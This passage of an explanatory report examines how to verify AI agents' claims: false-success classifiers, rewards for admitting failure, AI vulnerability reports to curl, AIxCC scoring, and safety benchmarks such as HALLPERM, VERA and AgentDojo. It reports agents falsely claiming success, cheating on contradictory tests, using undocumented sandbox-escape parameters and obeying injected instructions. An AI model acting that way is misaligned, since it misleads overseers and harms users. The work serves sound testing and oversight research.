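Its precision would fall in a company whose agents rarely make false claims. In this example, it wrongly flags about 5 percent of real successes. If that rate held and only 10 of the 1,000 runs were false successes, it would catch 7 of them but also flag about 53 real successes, so roughly one flag in eight would be correct.

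The classifier's lead over language-model judges is also smaller than the published comparison suggests. The best judge found 13 percent of the false successes when it flagged a tenth of the runs, but nearly half the runs in its test set were false successes, so even a perfect judge could have found only a little over a fifth of them. The classifier still leads clearly on AUROC, which doesn't depend on the proportion of false successes, by about 0.83 to 0.64. Combining the classifier and the judge raised AUROC slightly, to 0.855.

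The classifier may have partly learned the completion phrases that defined a false success, since a real success needed no such phrase. The score hardly changed when Advani removed the 30 most informative terms, which is reassuring, but the same tasks appeared in both training and testing.

The classifier needs new examples when the domain changes. It did well on models it had never seen, with an average AUROC of 0.91, but much worse when it moved between airline and retail tasks. Adding 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain raised the simplest version's AUROC from 0.69 to 0.83 but lowered a more complex version's from 0.66 to 0.54. Someone also has to establish the true outcome of those 200 runs, so the method reduces checking but doesn't eliminate it.

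The AppWorld classifier has an even higher AUROC, 0.95, but it was tested only on failed runs. It separates agents that claim success from agents that admit failure, which the status field already does. The score doesn't measure whether the classifier can tell a false success from a real one.

### A second party who can see the state

Advani suggests that false successes may have been rare in τ²-bench's telecom tasks because the customer had access to the device. In a ThinkingBox case, the customer couldn't see enough to tell that the task was unfinished. The customer asks about a support ticket for a missing parcel, and the agent correctly reports that the ticket is open. The customer replies, "Thanks, that solves it." But the company's rules require the agent to put the ticket on hold while the carrier investigates, and the agent has only looked up information.

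The customer had no access to the company's rules and no reason to doubt the answer. Access alone would not have helped with the insurance extension, because that customer could see the new payment date and would have been glad of it. A second party is most likely to catch a missing benefit, such as a refund that never arrives, and less likely to catch a mistake in the customer's favour. To catch these mistakes, the company needs an observer with access to both the records and the rules, such as a colleague or a judge with its own database tools.

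### Rewarding agents for admitting failure

Training an agent to report failure honestly is attractive because the report could then be useful where no check exists. The rewards have to be chosen carefully. Suppose a true claim of success earns 1, an admission of failure earns *h*, and a false claim costs *c*. An agent that thinks it has finished with probability *q* expects *q* − (1 − *q*)*c* from claiming success, so it does better to claim success only if

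*q* > (*c* + *h*)/(1 + *c*).

If *c* and *h* are both 0, the agent should claim success whenever there is any chance that it has finished. With *c* = 1 and *h* = 0, it should claim success only if that chance is above 50 percent, and with *c* = 4 only if it is above 80 percent. Adding a reward of 0.5 for admissions when *c* = 1 raises the threshold from 50 to 75 percent, but it also rewards agents that give up at once. A penalty for false claims avoids that problem, but if it is too high, agents will report failure on work they have finished, much as some models in *Honesty Is a Race* began to reject correct programs.

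This calculation assumes that the agent can estimate its own success reasonably well. It also requires a reliable check during training, since the reward must depend on whether the agent's claims are true. Developers would have to train agents on tasks with good checks and hope that accurate reporting carries over to tasks without them. OpenAI's training on impossible tasks does not settle whether it does.

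A simpler step is to give agents an acceptable way to stop. Zhong and colleagues kept sending agents back after failed submissions in most of their experiments. When they let agents end the run by flagging the task for a person, GPT-5's cheating rate on tasks with contradictory tests fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent. Performance on the original tasks dropped only slightly. The models weren't retrained, so some of the cheating evidently came from the software around them. But Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less, so the option to stop won't be enough for every model.

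## Security testing: claimed findings and demonstrated ones

Agents now search software for security flaws, and researchers test whether someone can talk an agent into doing harm. Both kinds of work depend on distinguishing claimed results from demonstrated ones, but they don't always need the same evidence. Someone fixing a flaw wants to know whether it is real, while someone judging an agent may care more about what it tried to do than whether it succeeded.

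### The cost of checking a reported flaw

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker do something the software should prevent. An agent needs to write only a few paragraphs to claim it has found one. To refute the claim, a maintainer of the software has to read the code, work out whether the described situation can occur, and check whether the documentation already warns about it.

Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a free program and library for internet transfers, describes a case in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). In May 2026, the curl project received a report on a scan of its code by Mythos, an Anthropic model. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, curl's security team upheld one, of low severity. According to the report's note on method, "confirmed" meant that the source code had been inspected a second time, not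 that the flaw had been triggered in curl.

A *reproducer* is a script or program that triggers the reported flaw. Requiring one moves work from the maintainers to whoever makes the claim, and replaces an argument about the code with a run that anyone can repeat. Stenberg asks for a reproducer with every report because the team needs one anyway to understand the problem and test the fix.

In November 2026, curl received a much larger set of findings from an Anthropic scanning service, this time with reproducers. The table compares the verdicts in *curl on OSS-Scanner* with those from May.

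| Maintainers' verdict | May scan | November scan |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 1 | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 1 | 36 |
| Not a bug, or wrong | 3 | 4 |
| Claimed vulnerabilities | 5 | 45 |

In November, 41 of the 45 claims identified a real problem, compared with two of five in May. The reproducers may have helped, but the May sample is tiny and the scans used different set-ups. The team accepted 11 percent of the November claims as vulnerabilities, or one in nine, compared with 20 percent in May. It had recently raised its threshold for the lowest severity level, which makes the November share look worse.

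A reproducer can show that a program behaves in a certain way, but someone who knows what the software is for still has to judge whether that behaviour matters. Many of the November findings involved situations that no user had ever run into. In one finding, safe and unsafe behaviour were reversed, and the proposed patch would have created the vulnerability it was meant to fix.

Invented reports used to be a serious nuisance for curl, but Stenberg says they have practically disappeared since spring 2026. The project now gets too many accurate ones. Its maintainers refused all vulnerability reports in July to recover from the load, and in October they moved the less serious reports to a public list so that others could help. By November they had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, according to *Actual curl rewrites in rust*. Agents have made reproducers much easier to write, so requiring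 a reproducer no longer limits the number of reports as it once did, though it still filters out claims that nobody can demonstrate.

Attackers face the same problem of unreliable claims: Anthropic reported in November 2025 that Claude had overstated its findings during a real intrusion campaign.

### A contest that pays for reproducible crashes

DARPA, the US defence research agency, gave credit only for findings that were reproduced in its AI Cyber Challenge. In the August 2025 final, systems from seven teams worked without human help for about 143 hours, finding and repairing flaws in real software. The organisers had planted most of the flaws. Zhang, Park and colleagues explain in *SoK* (2026) that the scoring reflects how much of a developer's time each submission would save or waste.

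Under the rules that AIxCC (2025) published, a system proves a vulnerability by submitting an input that crashes the program. The proof earns

2*τ* if the crash is reproducible, and 0 if it is not,

where *τ* falls from 1 to 0.5 over the time allowed. A working patch earns up to 6 points. A correct opinion on whether another tool's warning is valid earns at most 1, so the rules give some credit for judgement but more for a demonstration.

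The rules also multiply each challenge's total by

1 − (1 − *r*)^4,

where *r* is the share of the system's submissions that are accurate. Non-reproducible crashes reduce *r*. The penalty is mild at first. A system loses 6 percent of its score if half its submissions are wrong, and 13 percent if 60 percent are wrong. At 90 percent wrong, it loses about two-thirds.

Suppose a system has four valid proofs worth 2 points each and no errors. A wrong fifth submission would reduce its score from 8 to 7.99, and a correct one would raise it to 10, so the system should submit even if its chance of being right is only 1 percent. If it has already made four errors, that chance must be about 11 percent for submitting to be worthwhile. The multiplier does little to discourage an occasional guess, but the gate prevents a wrong guess from earning points. This works in a contest where software replays the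 crashes. If people had to check every submission, as at curl, a project would need a much harsher penalty for guessing.

Zhang and colleagues also describe a rule on patch credit that the organisers had to loosen. In the semifinal, a system had to reproduce a flaw itself to get credit for patching it, which put systems that were better at repair than discovery at a disadvantage. In the final, the organisers tested patches against crashes found by any team. They still required a demonstration, but it no longer had to come from the system that wrote the patch.

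Passing the crash test doesn't guarantee a good repair. For example, if a program crashes because it releases the same piece of memory twice, a patch could stop the crash by removing every instruction to release memory, but the program would then use more and more of it. AIxCC explicitly bans such patches and requires patches to pass tests of the program's normal functions.

According to DARPA, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws the organisers had not planted. These counts are more informative than a count of claims, but they cover only flaws the contest could test. The organisers excluded five projects from scoring because those projects had no harness, the small program that feeds test inputs to the code.

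### Unsafe words and unsafe calls

Researchers testing an agent's safety can count how often it says it will do something harmful, how often it makes a tool call that would cause the harm, or how often the harm occurs. These counts can produce very different failure rates.

In *HALLPERM*, Alam, Ahad and colleagues measured both what models wrote and which tool calls they made in the same 768 cases. They gave 16 models requests that required more power than the available tool appeared to offer. For example, a model with a tool that runs code in a sandbox (an isolated area) might be asked to run the code outside it. The tool had an undocumented parameter for this. In the system prompt, the researchers told the model to try its best anyway in half the cases and to use only documented parameters in the other half.

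The models put a risky hidden parameter in 0.78 percent of their calls, or about six calls. In 65.95 percent of cases, their text claimed or implied that they were using a power they had not been given. No model did either with a harmless weather tool, and excluding that tool raises the second rate to about 79 percent.

Neither figure measures harm, because no real service carried out the calls. In one case, a model called the code tool with only its documented parameter and said that the code would run outside the sandbox, but a real server would have kept it inside. The model's statement is evidence of what it was willing to do, but also a false report of what its call would achieve, much like an airline agent's false claim to have paid a refund.

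The rate for text may overstate intent. The researchers searched the text for phrases such as "outside the sandbox" and had GPT-4o-mini judge the matches. The judge agreed well with human labels on 100 cases, but the requests contained some of these phrases, so a model could match by repeating the request. The rate also rose from 64.6 to 67.3 percent when the system prompt told models to stay within the documentation. This may be because the judge sometimes counted text that mentioned a forbidden power without claiming to use it.

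The rate for calls, on the other hand, probably underestimates the rate of attempts. A call counted only if the model guessed the exact name of a hidden parameter. If the model invented a plausible name that the server did not recognise, the researchers counted the case separately, although the model may have been trying to do the same thing. Six calls are also too few to support the paper's finding that the stricter prompt reduced such calls by about a third.

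Alam and colleagues conclude that checking a call's parameters is not enough to show that an agent is safe. They are right, partly because a call with only permitted parameters can still do damage. But much of the gap between 0.78 and 65.95 percent may come from models that said they would do something they had no means of doing, so the gap does not mean that models nearly always hide unsafe behaviour behind safe calls.

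### Confirming harm from records

Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale*, present VERA, a framework from July 2026 that counts a violation only when the evidence confirms it. It runs agents in isolated copies of services such as e-mail, code hosting and payments. Each test specifies a harmful outcome and includes a program that checks for it, using the strongest evidence available:

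1. If the outcome would change the environment state, the program inspects that state.
2. If the state can't settle the matter, the program examines the record of tool calls and their results.
3. It relies on the agent's reply only when the reply is itself the violation, such as when the agent reveals a password.

This order guards against both false positives and false negatives. An agent may agree to a harmful request but change nothing, or say it refused after making the harmful call. Tool records are necessary because some harmful acts, such as reading a confidential file, may leave the environment unchanged.

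A second agent plays the attacker and adapts its messages over up to ten turns. If it claims that the target agent committed the violation, the checking program must confirm this. If it reports failure, VERA records a failure without running the check. The check therefore guards against false claims of success, but VERA may miss violations that the attacker overlooked. Feng and colleagues don't report how many claims the check overturned, so it isn't clear how much it changed the results.

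Across four agent frameworks, the average rate of confirmed violations was 90.6 percent when the attacker controlled only the user's messages and 93.9 percent when the attacker could also alter tool results. Agents completed 70.5 percent of the corresponding harmless tasks. Feng and colleagues explain that an agent usually has to meet several conditions to complete a harmless task, while a single harmful change is enough for a violation, so the difference doesn't mean that agents are better at harm than at useful work.

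The high rates also apply only to a persistent attacker and to services that let the harmful actions through, so they aren't estimates of how often agents cause harm in ordinary use. A language model writes each check as a program, which always gives the same verdict on the same evidence, but that verdict can be wrong. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a failure on a harmless task may mean the check was badly designed.

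### Attempts that fail by accident

A strict check of the final state can make an agent look safer than it is. *AGENTARMOR* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection to AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection attacks, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. AgentDojo counts an attack as successful only if the environment ends up exactly as the attacker wanted. If hidden instructions tell an agent to forward all of a user's unread e-mails, and the agent leaves out one e-mail or misspells the attacker's address, the benchmark records a failed attack even though the agent tried to obey the attacker.

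Wang and colleagues instead use four categories: no effect on the agent's actions, some of the required actions, all the actions but with wrong parameters, and a complete attack. A language model chooses the category after reading the instructions and the list of the agent's actions. This method captures attempts that AgentDojo misses, but brings back the weaknesses of language-model judges. The judge sees the actions but not their results, so it can't confirm that an e-mail arrived.

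The objection is strongest when researchers want to know what an agent is disposed to do. Suppose agents A and B each encounter 100 hidden instructions. A tries to follow 30 but completes only 10, because it often makes typing errors. B tries to follow 12 and also completes 10. A strict state check gives them the same safety score, even though A tries to obey attackers two and a half times as often. If A's next version stops making typing errors, it could complete three times as many attacks.

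Part of the objection is to all-or-nothing scoring rather than to state checks themselves. Forwarding 49 of 50 private e-mails is a serious leak even though the attacker wanted all 50. Counting the leaked e-mails would capture most of the harm without anyone having to judge intentions. It would still miss an attempt that changed nothing, which would show up only in the tool records.

| Question | Best signal | Main limitation |
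|---|---|---|
| Does the agent express willingness to do harm? | Its replies and reasoning text | It may repeat the request or claim powers it lacks |
| Does it try to do harm? | Its tool calls, including failed ones | Someone has to decide which calls count as attempts |
| Did harm occur in this environment? | The final state, plus records of what the agent read or disclosed | A failed attempt may leave no trace in the state |
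| Is a reported software flaw real? | A reproduction on an unmodified copy | It doesn't show how serious the flaw is |

One test can answer the three questions about an agent if it keeps the messages, the tool records and the final state, as VERA does. Reporting all three rates over the same runs would also show where attempts stop. If many harmful calls fail because a service rejects them, the protection comes from the service, and the same agent could be dangerous with a service that accepts them.

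Rewards therefore need different rules for credit and penalties. A failed refund should earn no credit, but an agent that tries to send customer data to a stranger and mistypes the address should still be penalised, because if it is rewarded as if it had behaved safely, it may try again and succeed.
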